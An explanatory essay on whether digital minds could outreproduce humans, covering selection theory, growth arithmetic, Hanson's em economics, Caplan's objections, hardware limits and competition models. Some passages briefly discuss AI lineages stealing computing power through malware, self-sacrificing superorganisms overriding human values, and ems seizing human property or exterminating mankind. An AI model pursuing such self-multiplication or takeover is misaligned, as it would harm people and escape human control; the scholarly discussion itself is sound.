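# Could digital minds outreproduce biological humans, and is reproductive fitness the right measure of which minds prevail?

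## Copying, selection and fitness: what the question means

Raising a human child takes nine months of pregnancy and then about two decades of feeding, schooling and care. Starting another copy of a trained computer program takes an available computer with enough memory and the time needed to load a file. The copy can do whatever the original could do as soon as it starts running.

In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares rough reproduction rates for humans and software minds. A couple can produce about one child a year, and a newborn takes about 15 years to reach sexual maturity, while a population of software minds might double in days or less. If such minds could also do what people do, they might come to outnumber or replace biological humans. The possibility looks most serious in virtual environments, such as online markets, networks or simulated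 worlds, where every participant has to act through a computer.

The contrast holds only from the second copy onward. Companies spend months and large sums of money training an AI model before there is anything to copy. A developer trains the model once, whereas a human parent has to repeat most of the work of raising a child each time.

### What digital minds are

A digital mind is a mind that runs as software, or an AI system that does the work of a mind. The term covers both AI systems and uploads, though no uploads exist.

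An upload, also called an emulation or "em", is a digital mind made by scanning a human brain and running a model of it on a computer. In the procedure Bostrom describes, technicians freeze the brain, slice it and scan the slices. Software then reconstructs a three-dimensional map of the neurons and the strength of each connection between them, and a large computer simulates the whole network.

Nobody is close to doing this with a human brain. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, found complete wiring maps only for small organisms such as the fruit fly and the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons. The largest piece of human brain imaged in enough detail to show individual synapses measures about one cubic millimetre, or 0.00007% of the whole. It holds roughly 16,000 identified cells, and people have fully checked the reconstruction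 of 104 neurons. Even a complete wiring map would not be enough. Zanichelli and colleagues reserve the word "emulation" for a model that reproduces the internal causes of a brain's behaviour as well as the behaviour. A language model trained on someone's diary would fail that test, and would probably make up an answer if asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out.

The nearest thing to a claimed upload is of a fruit fly's brain. In March 2026 the startup Eon Systems announced that it had connected an emulation of one, with over 125,000 neurons and 50 million synapses, to a simulated body, according to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*. People who work on brain emulation objected, including Carboncopies in *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded*. Троицкий вариант — Наука's *Можно ли запустить мозг по карте его связей?* (2026) (roughly, "Can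 you start a brain from the map of its connections?") explains that the wiring map ends at the neurons that drive the muscles, so Eon's engineers had to design the link from those neurons to the fly's joints themselves. By mid-October 2026 no peer-reviewed paper on the demonstration had appeared. In *The digital sphinx* (2026), a group led by Bingni Brunton at the University of Washington attached the wiring map of a worm to the simulated body of a fly and trained a small network to translate between the two. The fly walked convincingly, which shows that lifelike movement is weak evidence of an accurate emulation. Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer*, an optimistic essay whose author spent a year studying the problem, puts human brain emulation a few decades away.

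Developers already copy AI systems routinely. A trained AI model is stored as a very large set of numbers, called its weights. Anyone with the weights and suitable hardware can start an instance, which is one running copy, and then as many more as the hardware can hold. The weights stay on disk when instances stop, so a developer can reduce a model's running population to zero and bring it back the next morning, which has no close parallel in human life. A copy lineage consists of all the copies that descend from one original, including any that a developer has trained further.

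People disagree about whether an upload or an AI system would be conscious. In *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) define a digital mind more narrowly, as a computer system with a capacity for subjective experience. They surveyed 67 people with relevant expertise, and the median respondent thought it 90% likely that digital minds are possible in principle, but only 4.5% likely that one would exist by 2025. Caviola and Saad warn that their sample probably has too many people who find the idea plausible or important, so others may be more sceptical.

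A program does not have to be conscious to compete with humans. It can outbid a human trader, for example, whether or not it has any subjective experience. Bostrom built one of his scenarios on this point, describing a technologically advanced society full of intricate, efficient systems that are not conscious and have displaced everyone who was.

### When copying becomes selection

Copying alone changes nothing about which kinds of thing are common. If every program on a network doubles every day, the mixture stays the same. For one kind to gain on another there must be natural selection, the process by which heritable variants that leave more successors become more common. The evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, reduced Darwin's argument to three conditions:

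1. Variation: the members of a population differ.
2. Inheritance: offspring take after their parents.
3. Differential propagation: different variants survive and reproduce at different rates.

In Lewontin's original wording, parents must pass on fitness itself. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, points out that this is stricter than necessary. Suppose tall individuals have more offspring than short ones in one generation, and height runs in families. The next generation will be taller, even if height no longer affects how many offspring anyone has. It is enough for the trait to pass from parent to child, and Lewontin's later version of the conditions reflects this.

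Lewontin's conditions are very general. He names no mechanism of inheritance, so both genes and culture can meet the second condition. He does not require scarcity either. Two strains of bacteria with more broth than they can eat are under selection if one divides faster. An "individual" can be a molecule, a cell, a population or a species, provided that it varies, reproduces and passes something on.

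Software can meet the conditions too. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) gives the example of the algorithms that recommend content on streaming services and social media. Platforms use different algorithms (variation). Engineers fine-tune one that keeps people watching, so the next version resembles the last (inheritance). They discontinue the ones that fail to hold attention (differential propagation). Over time the surviving algorithms become better at holding attention, even if nobody intended to make the service addictive.

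Godfrey-Smith argues that the distinction between natural and artificial selection has no theoretical importance within biology, because preference and choice also play a large part in many cases of "natural" selection. On his view, this can be called natural selection even when engineers do the choosing. Who chooses may still greatly affect what gets chosen, but Lewontin's conditions don't settle whether it does.

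### Fitness and the arithmetic of growth

Reproductive fitness, in the simplest sense, is a variant's expected success in leaving successors in a given environment. Godfrey-Smith quotes a textbook definition of it as the average number of offspring an individual leaves, relative to the population average. Philosophers of biology have proposed rival definitions, but this one is enough to start with.

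Fitness depends on the environment. Lewontin describes test-tube experiments by Spiegelman and his colleagues in which an enzyme copies strands of RNA. When a substance that hinders copying was present, the ordinary RNA took 4.1 minutes to double and a resistant mutant took 2.0. In 41 minutes, the ordinary type would multiply about a thousandfold and the mutant about 1.5 million-fold. Without the substance, both types doubled every minute and the mutant had no advantage. Similarly, a program that spreads through every server on a network would leave no copies in a town without electricity.

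Time also matters, but a count of offspring leaves it out. Godfrey-Smith imagines two types of organism, A and B. Every individual splits into two, but A takes one day to split and B takes two. Type A therefore grows by a factor of 2 each day and type B by a factor of √2, about 1.41. Starting from one of each, there are 1,024 As and 32 Bs after ten days. The two types are equally fit if fitness is a count of offspring, yet A has almost taken over. This matters when comparing humans with software, because they differ more in generation length than in anything else.

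To handle time, let r be the rate at which a population grows per head: new arrivals minus departures, per member, per unit of time. As long as r stays constant, a population that starts at size N₀ has, after time t, the size

N(t) = N₀·e^(rt)

A population doubles when e^(rt) = 2, so its doubling time is ln 2 / r, or about 0.693 / r. A human population that grows by 1% a year doubles in roughly 69 years. A population of instances that doubles every day has an r of 0.693 per day. At that rate, a single instance would have more than eight billion descendants after 33 days.

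The last figure mainly shows how quickly the formula stops applying. Every instance occupies hardware, and once the available machines are full, the number of instances can grow only as fast as people or other machines install new ones. Shulman and Bostrom (2020) write in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* that software can be copied exactly, quickly and easily if the hardware is available, and that the number of digital minds could then grow exponentially or faster until some other constraint binds. The growth rate r also depends on how many instances stop, so a service that starts a million instances a day and stops a million has an r of zero, however quickly each one starts.

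### Two senses of "outcompeted"

Bostrom distinguishes two ways a group can be outcompeted by one that grows faster. It is outcompeted absolutely if it gradually loses its resources to the faster group until it has none left and becomes extinct, which is the usual outcome in biology when one type of organism outcompetes another. A group that is outcompeted only relatively can live on indefinitely, perhaps in undiminished numbers, while its shares of the population and the wealth keep shrinking.

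A small example of the relative sense is a group of 1,000 that exactly replaces itself alongside a rival group that starts with 10 members and doubles every year.

| Year | Steady group | Doubling group | Steady group's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 10 | 99% |
| 5 | 1,000 | 320 | 76% |
| 10 | 1,000 | 10,240 | 9% |
| 20 | 1,000 | 10,485,760 | 0.01% |

The steady group's share falls even though none of its members has died early or gone without children. Its share would still fall if the group were growing, but more slowly than the other, because the ratio between two populations changes at a rate set by the difference between their growth rates, r. If that difference lasts, however small it is, the slower group's share approaches zero.

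A group's share of the population can also change separately from its share of wealth. If the thousand own the land and the machines, and the ten million rent from them, the thousand may still hold most of the wealth. But Bostrom questions whether a shrinking minority could keep faster-growing competitors from taking its property in the long run. If it couldn't, its relative decline would eventually lead to extinction.

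Bostrom drew the distinction for a contest between what he calls eudaemonic agents, which keep consciousness and activities valued for their own sake, and agents that have given these up for efficiency. An upload could be either kind. The two senses also apply to competition between humans and digital minds, but Bostrom's view of who ought to win does not, since he sees no fundamental moral difference between a mind that runs on neurons and one that runs on silicon.

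### Three questions that are easy to run together

"Could digital minds outreproduce us?" may mean at least three things. All three concern what would happen; whether it would be good is a separate, ethical question.

Starting another copy of a digital mind plainly takes less time than producing another human. Whether the number of digital minds would keep rising is harder to say, because somebody has to pay for the chips and electricity, and whoever controls the weights has to want more instances. The economist Robin Hanson describes in detail a scenario in which copied uploads fill the labour market. Uploads remain hypothetical, and companies mostly decide how many instances of existing AI systems run.

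Digital minds could multiply faster than humans without displacing them. Many bacteria can double in less than an hour, yet they have not displaced the animals they live among, largely because the two depend on different resources. Digital minds and humans would need some of the same things, such as paid work, energy and land. Humans would be outcompeted in relative terms if their population simply grew more slowly than that of digital minds, but in absolute terms only if digital minds took something people cannot live without or bid its price above what people could afford.

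Whether multiplying faster amounts to prevailing depends partly on what one counts and partly on whether numbers bring control. Shulman and Bostrom note that it may be unclear whether an exact copy of a mind is a new person or the same person running twice. A thousand identical instances could therefore count as a thousand people or as one, though they belong to a single copy lineage either way. As for control, a company might run a million instances of one model, far outnumbering its staff, and the staff could still stop them all with a single command.

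## Why copying could favour digital minds: the economic argument

A company can stop a million instances with one command, but it must first decide to start them and pay for the machines they run on. Economists who expect digital minds to multiply think running them would be profitable. If a copy earns more than its hardware costs, people will keep making copies until the profit is gone. Hanson worked through this argument for uploads in *If Uploads Come First* (1994), and Bostrom refers his readers to that essay for the economics.

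### From one contract lawyer to a profession of copies

Hanson assumes that people will learn to copy brains before they learn to program a machine as capable as a human. That order now looks unlikely, since AI systems already do a good deal of skilled work while uploads remain hypothetical. But the core of his reasoning requires only that employers will pay for a mind's work and that the mind is cheap to copy.

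He asks the reader to imagine an upload who works as a contract lawyer and doesn't care whether more beings like herself exist. Somebody offers to pay for a copy of her. The original would keep her job and her spouse, and the copy would start from scratch. She might agree if she thought the copy's life would be worth living, which depends on whether it could earn enough to cover some minimum standard of living.

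The copy starts as an adult and a trained lawyer. It doesn't need savings, because it can borrow the price of its hardware and repay the loan from its wages. Suppose (the figures are invented) that contract lawyers earn $100,000 a year, that loan repayments and electricity come to $12,000, and that the upload would want at least $3,000 for everything else. A copy is then worth making at any wage above $15,000.

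So she makes one copy, and then another. Each copy adds to the supply of lawyers and lowers the wage slightly, and she stops only when the wage reaches her minimum. Hanson allows that most uploads may not want to do this, but a few willing lawyers could supply the whole market, provided there are enough of them that they can't collude to keep wages up. Wages settle near the lowest income that any capable upload lawyer will accept, and a large fraction of all contract lawyers are copies of that upload. The profession has more members than ever, but human lawyers who cannot live on $15,000 leave it.

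Uploads would move more slowly into trades in which none of them has any training. Investors would lend one copy the money to learn the trade and recover it from the labour of many further copies, much as a software company recovers the cost of writing a program.

Falling wages also change which uploads keep copying themselves. Plenty of people might accept the life of an upload lawyer at $50,000 a year, but at $15,000 only those who value being alive even when life is hard would. Their copies would share that outlook almost exactly, far more closely than children share their parents'. Investors would speed up this selection by seeking out such people, because they are the most likely to repay a loan. Hanson expects the values of a few extreme early uploads to become dominant quickly, including an unusual attitude to death. An upload who thinks losing a failed copy is little worse than forgetting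 a drunken party will take profitable gambles that others refuse.

Two things could stop wages from falling. Uploads might refuse to make more copies at the going rate, or they might become so poor that cutting wages further would harm their work more than it saved. Hanson expects selection to gradually remove this reluctance to copy, which leaves poverty as the limit. Economists call this the Malthusian limit, where population has grown until average income only just covers the cost of staying in existence. Hanson does not expect uploads to become as poor as possible, since lineages that copy recklessly lose out in the long run.

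These changes would be gradual, because early uploads would lack good bodies, employers would need time to absorb new workers, and a large family of near-identical minds might do badly at creative work. Hanson thinks janitors would keep their jobs longer than programmers, which suggests that work already done on computers is the most exposed.

### What *The Age of Em* changed

In his 2016 book *The Age of Em*, Hanson describes a whole society of uploads, or ems. His wage argument is still central, but he is more definite about how far wages would fall. In a passage published by Econlib, he expects them to fall to near the full cost of the hardware that an em's brain runs on. He assumes that enough ems are willing to copy themselves to fill new jobs, and that they have not organised to avoid competing with each other.

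He also argues that copying would make pay more equal. Once the best lawyer is as easy to copy as anyone else, talent is no longer scarce, and most of the extra pay for it disappears, though wealth could stay as unequal as before. An em economy would hire more lawyers and fewer janitors than a human one.

The essay gave no figure for the speed of growth, but for the book Hanson chose an economy that doubles every month. Bryan Caplan, an economist who wrote a long critique, quotes the two estimates behind this. The first is based on 3D printers that can print about half of their own components in about three days. If the other half took ten times as long, a printer could reproduce itself in five weeks. The second is based on past jumps in growth. Farming economies grew much faster than foraging ones, and industrial economies much faster than farming ones. Another jump of similar size would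 cut the doubling time to between a week and a month. Hanson calls this a weak clue.

In 2004 Bostrom made the more sweeping claim that no economy could keep up with uploads that could copy themselves freely. Average income can rise only while the economy grows faster than the population. Bostrom credits the gains of the last two centuries to two peculiarities of humans, who reproduce slowly and want fewer children than they could support. Neither would limit the number of uploads. A government that promised every upload a minimum income would go bankrupt no matter how fast its economy grew. Even settling space at the speed of light would not help for long, because the resources within reach would grow only polynomially, while an unchecked population grows exponentially.

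Uploads need hardware, which limits how many can exist, so the economic argument makes sense as a claim about population pressure. Uploads would multiply until they reached the number the economy could support, and average income would fall until they could no longer afford frequent copying. Shulman and Bostrom expect wages to approach the cost of keeping a machine running as natural resources become the limiting factor. Until then, a growing economy might leave digital workers with income above that cost. Once wages fell that low, they might be too low to keep a human alive.

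### What copying gives a digital mind

*Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds* (Sotala, 2012) lists many uses of copying besides cheap labour, and they do not all depend on the same conditions.

The most obvious advantage of copying is that a copy needs no childhood. Sotala cites an estimate that raising a child in the United States cost between $216,000 and $252,000 over 18 years, and many people then need years of further training. The owner of a digital mind can also delete it and start a copy of the newest edition, so a whole workforce could be replaced in an afternoon. Shulman and Bostrom think economic pressure could make this very frequent, which would mean enormous numbers of short lives.

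Copies also inherit whatever the original has learned. Cold Takes' *Digital People Would Be An Even Bigger Deal* describes a person who makes hundreds of copies, has each learn a skill in a different way, then keeps the most successful one and copies it, which no human school can do with its best student. Sotala imagines minds that also exchange single skills as self-contained modules. This would work only if a skill can be separated from the rest of the mind that learned it, which may be difficult with a brain that nobody fully understands.

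A stored copy is also a backup. Hanson points out that an upload who loses its body and brain could resume from its latest backup, losing only the experiences since then. Employers could also save a worker in a rested and eager state, run it until it tires, delete it and start again from the saved version. But pirates who stole a single copy might make millions of illicit copies and put them to work as slaves.

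Digital minds can also be run at different speeds. A mind that runs 10% faster than its rival gains more than a month of thinking in a year. Shulman and Bostrom expect digital minds with humanlike abilities to run at least thousands of times faster than people, given enough hardware. Doubling a mind's speed roughly doubles the hardware cost, until the speed is well beyond human. An owner with a fixed number of machines therefore has to choose between many slow copies and a few fast ones.

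More processors do not always buy more speed. Sotala cites Amdahl's law, which says that if a program can spread a fraction f of its work over n processors, it runs faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − f) + f/n)

With f at 0.95 and a thousand processors, the gain is about 20-fold. Fast minds also have to wait for slow colleagues. Hanson expected early uploads to gain little from extra speed while most of their co-workers were human and the machinery around them moved at a human pace. Fast minds would wait less in a virtual environment where most participants are software.

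The last advantage is coordination. Large groups of humans struggle to provide things that benefit everyone, since each member can leave the work to the rest. Copies that shared one set of goals would not have this problem. In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, Shulman (2010) argues that evolutionary pressures would favour "superorganisms", groups of related emulations that are ready to sacrifice themselves for the group. Sotala explains that an emulation with many copies may accept its own deletion as long as the others survive. A group of such emulations can take risks and make sacrifices that would break up an ordinary firm, so it should do well against groups whose members look after themselves. Shulman warns that superorganisms could override human values, but thinks they could also make global coordination problems easier to solve.

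Copies might not stay so devoted. They begin to diverge as soon as they start living separate lives, and Hanson expects some families of copies to be very loyal while others fight constantly. He even suggests that an upload with a million near-duplicates would try hard to be different from them, including in its values. An AI developer could try to train selfishness out of a model before copying it. With an upload, somebody would first have to find a person willing to die for copies of himself, and the copies would have to keep feeling that way.

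A digital mind may also be cheaper to maintain. It needs no food, housing or medicine, and Shulman and Bostrom expect its hardware to cost much less than supporting a human body. The mind with the lowest expenses can undercut everyone else on wages.

### Hardware sets the pace

All of these advantages depend on having computing capacity to run on. The number of copies in a lineage equals the total computing capacity, multiplied by the lineage's share of it and divided by the capacity each copy needs, a formula that does not include copying speed.

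Suppose that one million copies fill all the capacity open to them, and that each copy goes on needing the same amount. If capacity grows 2.5-fold a year, then after ten years there is room for

1,000,000 × 2.5¹⁰ ≈ 9.5 billion copies,

which is more than the number of people alive. If capacity grows by 3% a year, there is room for 1.34 million. The minds and the ease of copying them are identical in the two cases. Copies that could double every day would need only about 13 days to go from one million to 9.5 billion, so in the fast case they would spend nearly all of the decade waiting for machines.

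The starting number and both growth rates are illustrative, but 2.5 is close to recent experience. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in November 2026 that AI computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold in a year. In January 2026, Epoch AI had estimated that the total had grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. It also gives a figure of exactly 2.5 for growth in the new capacity added each quarter, rather than in the total. That rate was roughly sixfold in 2023, and Epoch AI sees some signs of further slowing, though they are not statistically significant. Since the total is the sum of past additions minus retired chips, its growth should drift towards 2.5-fold as long as additions keep growing at that pace.

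The example's weaker assumption is that each copy always needs the same hardware. In the year when raw capacity grew 2.6-fold, the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold by Epoch AI's measure. A million copies multiplying at that rate would number about 4.2 trillion after ten years, over 400 times as many as in the first calculation. Small differences in an annual growth rate become very large over a decade, which is a good reason not to treat any of these totals as a forecast.

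There are physical reasons too. According to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026), the world's AI chips already needed over 10 gigawatts of power in January 2026, about twice what New York City uses. If chips became no more efficient, ten years of 2.5-fold annual growth would raise that to about 95,000 gigawatts. Chips will become more efficient, but they are very unlikely to improve by a factor of thousands. Money is another constraint. Companies' capital spending on AI is approaching $1 trillion a year, and Epoch AI thinks the production of computing capacity could not speed up much further without dramatic economic changes.

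A single lineage of digital minds can grow faster than the world's total computing power for a while by taking over machines that ran something else. OpenAI and Anthropic have recently increased their computing power faster than the world as a whole, which they can do only until they have most of it. A lineage could also steal computing power. Sotala estimated that a digital mind could run 12,000 copies if it broke into as many personal computers as the best malware authors of his day, assuming the computers were a hundred times more powerful and each copy needed a fairly modest amount of computing power. Those copies could do a lot of damage, but they would be a small population compared with humanity.

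### Caplan's objections

Hanson expects ems to loosen the hardware limit by supplying the labour to build more hardware. Caplan assumes for the sake of argument that ems exist, but denies that they would bring the economy anywhere near doubling every month. He expects hundreds of bottlenecks, including zoning, regulation, scarce natural resources and any crucial task that ems do badly and slow humans have to finish. He would be amazed if ems even doubled the world's annual growth rate.

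Hanson, in *Caplan on Age of Em*, replied that someone could have used the same reasoning to rule out farming or industry, but people eventually overcame the obstacles that delayed both. He argued that a city or nation that saw a chance to dominate the world would have a strong reason to remove obstacles. Caplan (2016) answered that an economy doubling every month would have to overcome an accelerating series of bottlenecks, because bigger and faster changes run into more of them. He put the chance of monthly doubling, if ems existed, at one in a million at best.

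Hanson has shown that growth can jump, but two earlier jumps are too little evidence that it can jump as far as he says. Digital minds could displace human workers without monthly doubling, though. At 2.5-fold growth in capacity, the copies in the example above overtake the human population within ten years. AI hardware has grown at about that rate despite zoning restrictions and power shortages. Caplan could fairly answer that one industry can grow quickly from a small base while the economy around it hardly changes, and that the bottlenecks will tighten as the industry gets larger.

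Bill Woolsey, a reader of Caplan's, raised a different problem when he asked why anybody would want ever more ems. In Malthus's account, sexual desire drove human population growth, and ems have no equivalent. A sensible owner builds hardware for some purpose and runs only as much software as that purpose requires. Woolsey had asked a few days earlier what ems would produce, and Hanson had replied that a subsistence economy mostly produces what its members need to subsist, which for ems means computers, energy and cooling. That reply doesn't explain why such an economy would come about. Hanson's 1994 essay does suggest a motive. While a copy earns more than it costs, a lender can profit from making another, and over time the lineages that put their earnings into more copies outgrow those that spend them. This requires the earnings to belong to somebody who wants to reinvest them. A company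 that runs AI systems for paying customers has no reason to start another instance when the customers stop paying.

Caplan's other main objection, made in July 2016, is that most ems would in effect be slaves with little human personality. He thinks most people would not regard ems as human, so the law would not protect them. Humans would choose which brains to copy and on what terms, and would prefer docile ones. Owners could run a few dozen test copies under threat of death to learn exactly how much an em can do, then punish any later copy that did less. Ems bred for docility would be unlikely to rebel.

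Hanson objected that slavery has been uncommon in history even where competition was fierce, and that threats of pain seem to motivate only routine physical work. He argued that the best analogy for ems is the few hundred most productive people alive, who are not tortured into being productive. Caplan replied that this evidence comes from workers who are free to quit, whereas Stalin's nuclear scientists were not free to quit and still built a bomb quickly. In *Caplan Debate Status*, Hanson argued that because the first scans would destroy the brain, the first people scanned would either expect decent treatment for their ems or be killed against their will. Another reader, Peter McCluskey, noted that an owner who checked on a fast em once a day would be checking only about once every three or four years of the em's life, too seldom to supervise slave labour well.

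Hanson's case seems stronger for work that needs judgement, since one Soviet programme is weak evidence for a claim about an entire economy. But Caplan has found a real gap in the argument from wages, which assumes that the upload decides whether to copy itself. With AI systems, whoever controls the weights decides. If Caplan is right about ems' docility, they could outnumber humans many times over, but humans would still be in charge.

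### Laws against copying

Hanson expected a fierce political reaction to wage competition from "machine-people", and thought that states might ban uploading or restrict copying. He doubted that a ban would hold. Without a world government or strong agreements between states, some country would go ahead, and even with either in place, people might copy in secret and use cryptography to hide it. He thought delay could make matters worse because computers would keep getting cheaper, so when the ban failed, the first uploads would spread faster and take a larger share of the jobs.

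He would rather tax uploads and their copies and pay the proceeds to people who lose from the change. He admits in a footnote that, if each copy is counted separately, the poor would be paying the relatively rich.

Hanson may be too quick to dismiss legal limits. To keep wages up, a law would only have to prevent copying on a scale large enough to flood a labour market. Copying on that scale takes buildings full of chips and a great deal of electricity, which are much harder to hide than a file. Getting countries to agree would still be difficult, because a state that allows copying could sell its cheap labour over the network to customers in states that don't.

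### Growing richer with a shrinking share

Hanson thought humans could prosper in an upload economy. It would lower what people could earn by working but raise total wealth, and people who owned some of the land, buildings and companies would receive part of the gain. If most humans held a similar mix of assets, including shares in the firms that lend to uploads, and if enough of the uploads' wages went to repay those loans, most humans would come out ahead. They could stop working and get "richer and richer". But he warned people who did not want to become highly copied uploads that their descendants would be a "rich but marginalized lineage".

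Both halves of that phrase can be true at once. Suppose, again with invented figures, that humans own everything at first. They spend much of their income, so their wealth grows by 10% a year, while uploads reinvest nearly all they earn, so total wealth grows by 50% a year. After ten years humans are about 2.6 times as rich as they were, but own 4.5% of the total. Under the earlier distinction, uploads have outcompeted humans relatively but not absolutely.

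Caplan thinks "marginalized" is a strange word for the owners of an economy, and compares them to shareholders of a car company who never assemble a car. He has a point as long as humans own most of the assets. Hanson replied that he had used the language of people who complain about humans no longer being at the centre of the action. When a reader of Caplan's critique suggested that humans would control the ems from the beginning, Hanson answered that control isn't always so easy, citing stockholders and public firms today.

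People who own nothing but their ability to work would see their wages fall with everyone else's, possibly below what a human needs to live on, and would have no investments to make up the loss. In 1994, Hanson advised them to diversify, for example by exchanging part of their future wages for shares in a mutual fund. He conceded that financial institutions and tax law made this hard, and that many people would not do it even if they could.

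Ownership also has to last. Hanson argues that it might, because ems would depend on the same courts, banks and contracts as humans, so seizing human property would put their own at risk. For the same reason, he warned in 1994 against treating uploads as property, noting that slaves and other segregated classes have often rebelled. Caplan doubts that shared institutions would be enough. Fast ems would pass through many generations in one human year, and he calculates that if each generation had only a 0.5% chance of seizing everything, the chance per human year would be around 40%. This calculation implies about a hundred generations a year and treats each generation's decision as independent. Generations that copied their values and laws from their predecessors would behave more alike, which would lower the total risk for any given chance per generation. Hanson said only that a comfortable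 retirement for humans was "a reasonable hope". Under Caplan's account of their October 2016 debate, Hanson clarified that he had meant to put the chance of ems exterminating mankind within a year of their creation at 30% at most.

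## Models of competition in virtual environments and over shared resources

Hanson and Caplan argued mostly in words, which makes it hard to tell how strong each effect is or which is stronger. The economist Tyler Cowen made this complaint in *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?* (Marginal Revolution, 2023), replying to the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, who had argued that natural selection probably does favour AIs. Cowen pointed out that biology and economics have many formal models, and asked why nobody had used them before reaching such extreme conclusions.

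Cowen wanted any such model to include two things. The first is that, at least in the early days, people will reproduce and recommend the AIs that please them, as they did when they preferred GPT-4 to GPT-3.5, so AIs will evolve to please people. The second is that people can use contracts to tie an AI's rewards to its results, much as they do with employees. If the AIs dislike risk, Cowen expects them to shirk too much, though under many conditions they would still do a fair amount of work. If they did nothing useful, people might stop investing in them, and they would stop spreading.

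### A virtual environment as a habitat

A digital mind can live entirely inside a virtual environment such as an online market, where it perceives, acts and earns directly, while humans take part through screens and keyboards, at human speed. A mind running a thousand times faster than a human trader would experience the trader's half-second reaction to a price as a delay of more than eight minutes.

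Hanson observed in 1994 that a virtual reality built for fun can be anything, but one used for real work has to reflect the physical, software, knowledge or social world it represents. A simulated warehouse, for example, is useful for work only if it shows where the real boxes are. He therefore expected many uploads to stay familiar with physical objects for a long time. The advantage digital minds get from working in a virtual environment should be largest in fields such as programming or mathematics, where little outside the computer needs to be checked or moved.

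The habitat also uses physical resources. Hanson imagined billions of uploads living in one high-rise building, if it had enough power and cooling. He calculated that a 7-millimetre-tall upload running about 260 times faster than a human might use 16 watts, assuming nanomechanical computers that nobody has built. A billion of them would need 16 gigawatts, about one and a half times what all the world's AI chips needed in January 2026.

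*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) lists what serves as a habitat for an AI lineage: markets, energy and hardware supply, law, and the human population. People also depend on most of the items other than the human population.

### When one population excludes another

The standard model of two competing populations is a pair of equations named after Alfred Lotka and Vito Volterra. Let H be the number of humans and D the number of instances:

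dH/dt = r_H · H · (1 − (H + a·D) / K_H)

dD/dt = r_D · D · (1 − (D + b·H) / K_D)

K_H is the number of humans the environment could support if there were no digital minds, and K_D is the number of instances it could support if there were no humans. The rates r_H and r_D are how fast each population grows when it has plenty of room. The number of people that one instance displaces is a, and the number of instances that one person displaces is b. Each bracket is the fraction of room still free for that population, which stops growing when the fraction reaches zero.

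What happens in the long run depends on two comparisons.

| | b·K_H is less than K_D | b·K_H is more than K_D |
|---|---|---|
| **a·K_D is less than K_H** | Both populations survive | Humans exclude digital minds |
| **a·K_D is more than K_H** | Digital minds exclude humans | Whichever gets far enough ahead excludes the other |

The product a·K_D is the total room that a full digital population takes from humans. As an invented example, suppose the world has room for 10 billion humans or 1 trillion instances, and each human displaces one instance. If each instance takes up 0.1% of the room one person needs, the human population settles at about 9 billion. At 0.5% it falls to about 5 billion, and at 1% or more humans die out. More efficient chips do not help humans if people use the savings to run more instances, since halving what each instance needs and doubling the number of instances leaves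 the total unchanged.

The growth rates r_H and r_D do not appear in the table. They determine how quickly the competition ends, but can affect its outcome only in the bottom right-hand case, where a head start matters. So in this model, too, fast copying alone would not let digital minds displace humans.

In the extreme case, only the strongest competitor for a resource survives, which ecologists call competitive exclusion, or Gause's principle. *Competitive exclusion and coexistence in a model with age-structured resource* (2026) explains that the strongest competitor is typically the one with the largest basic reproduction number, which is the number of successors an individual leaves when resources are plentiful. This number doesn't measure how quickly those successors arrive. The Substack blog alexwasburne, whose author has a doctorate in theoretical biology, applies a related rule by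 the ecologist David Tilman to AI. When species compete for one limiting resource, the winner is the one that can still replicate when the resource is scarcest, because it depletes the resource until the others can't replicate. Under this rule, being able to survive on little of the resource matters more than copying quickly.

*Serious Games* (2025) suggests modelling competition between humans and AI as a war of attrition, in which both sides' losses grow until one withdraws and gives up the resource. If a digital mind needs less upkeep than a human, it can hold out for longer, though the two sides might also settle on a convention for sharing.

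If separate habitats make a and b zero, each population grows to its own limit. But living in different places is not enough to make them zero. Two towns whose residents never meet still compete if they pump water from the same aquifer. Similarly, a person who never goes online may pay more for electricity because a data centre has opened nearby. Spatial separation can weaken competitive exclusion in nature, but mainly when each species lives on local resources, and computers draw on regional grids and worldwide supply chains.

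The equations leave out a good deal about humans. Many people have fewer children than they could feed, so K_H is not what limits human numbers. Digital minds might also help to grow food or build power stations, which would make the competition coefficient, a, negative. And people usually buy resources rather than take them directly from each other, so whether one group deprives another depends on wages, prices and who owns what.

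### Hanson's growth model

In 2001 Hanson, in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, put his wage argument into a standard model of economic growth. Output is

Y = A · L^α · K^β · M^γ

where A is the level of technology, L is labour, M is ordinary computers and K is every other kind of capital. Labour is the number of human workers plus the number of machines intelligent enough to replace them. Hanson assumes that investors can build any kind of capital instantly and that nothing wears out. Computer prices keep falling at a steady rate. The exponents add up to less than 1, so doubling every input less than doubles output.

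At first, a machine that could replace a worker costs more than it would earn, so nobody builds one. Ordinary computers make people more productive, and wages rise with output per person. Once replacement machines become worth building, investors divide their money between them and ordinary computers until both pay the same return. From then on, wages have to fall as fast as computer prices.

Hanson's main example uses values he considers conservative. Technology improves by 1% a year, the human population grows by 1.5%, and computer prices halve every two years. Without machine workers, the economy grows by 4.3% a year and doubles in 16 years. With them, it grows by 45% a year and doubles in 18 months. Wages halve every two years, and the number of machine workers has to double in less than 11 months to produce both the growth and the fall in wages. Hanson notes that wages might drop below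 what a human needs to survive if machines need less to keep running. Yet human incomes could rise quickly if people kept a constant share of the capital, including claims on what the machines earn.

One way human wages could recover is if people pay for the status of being served by a real person. If human labour's exponent stayed at 0.05 instead of falling to zero, because some jobs could only be done by humans, wages would rise with the economy again, and output would double every 27 months instead of every 18.

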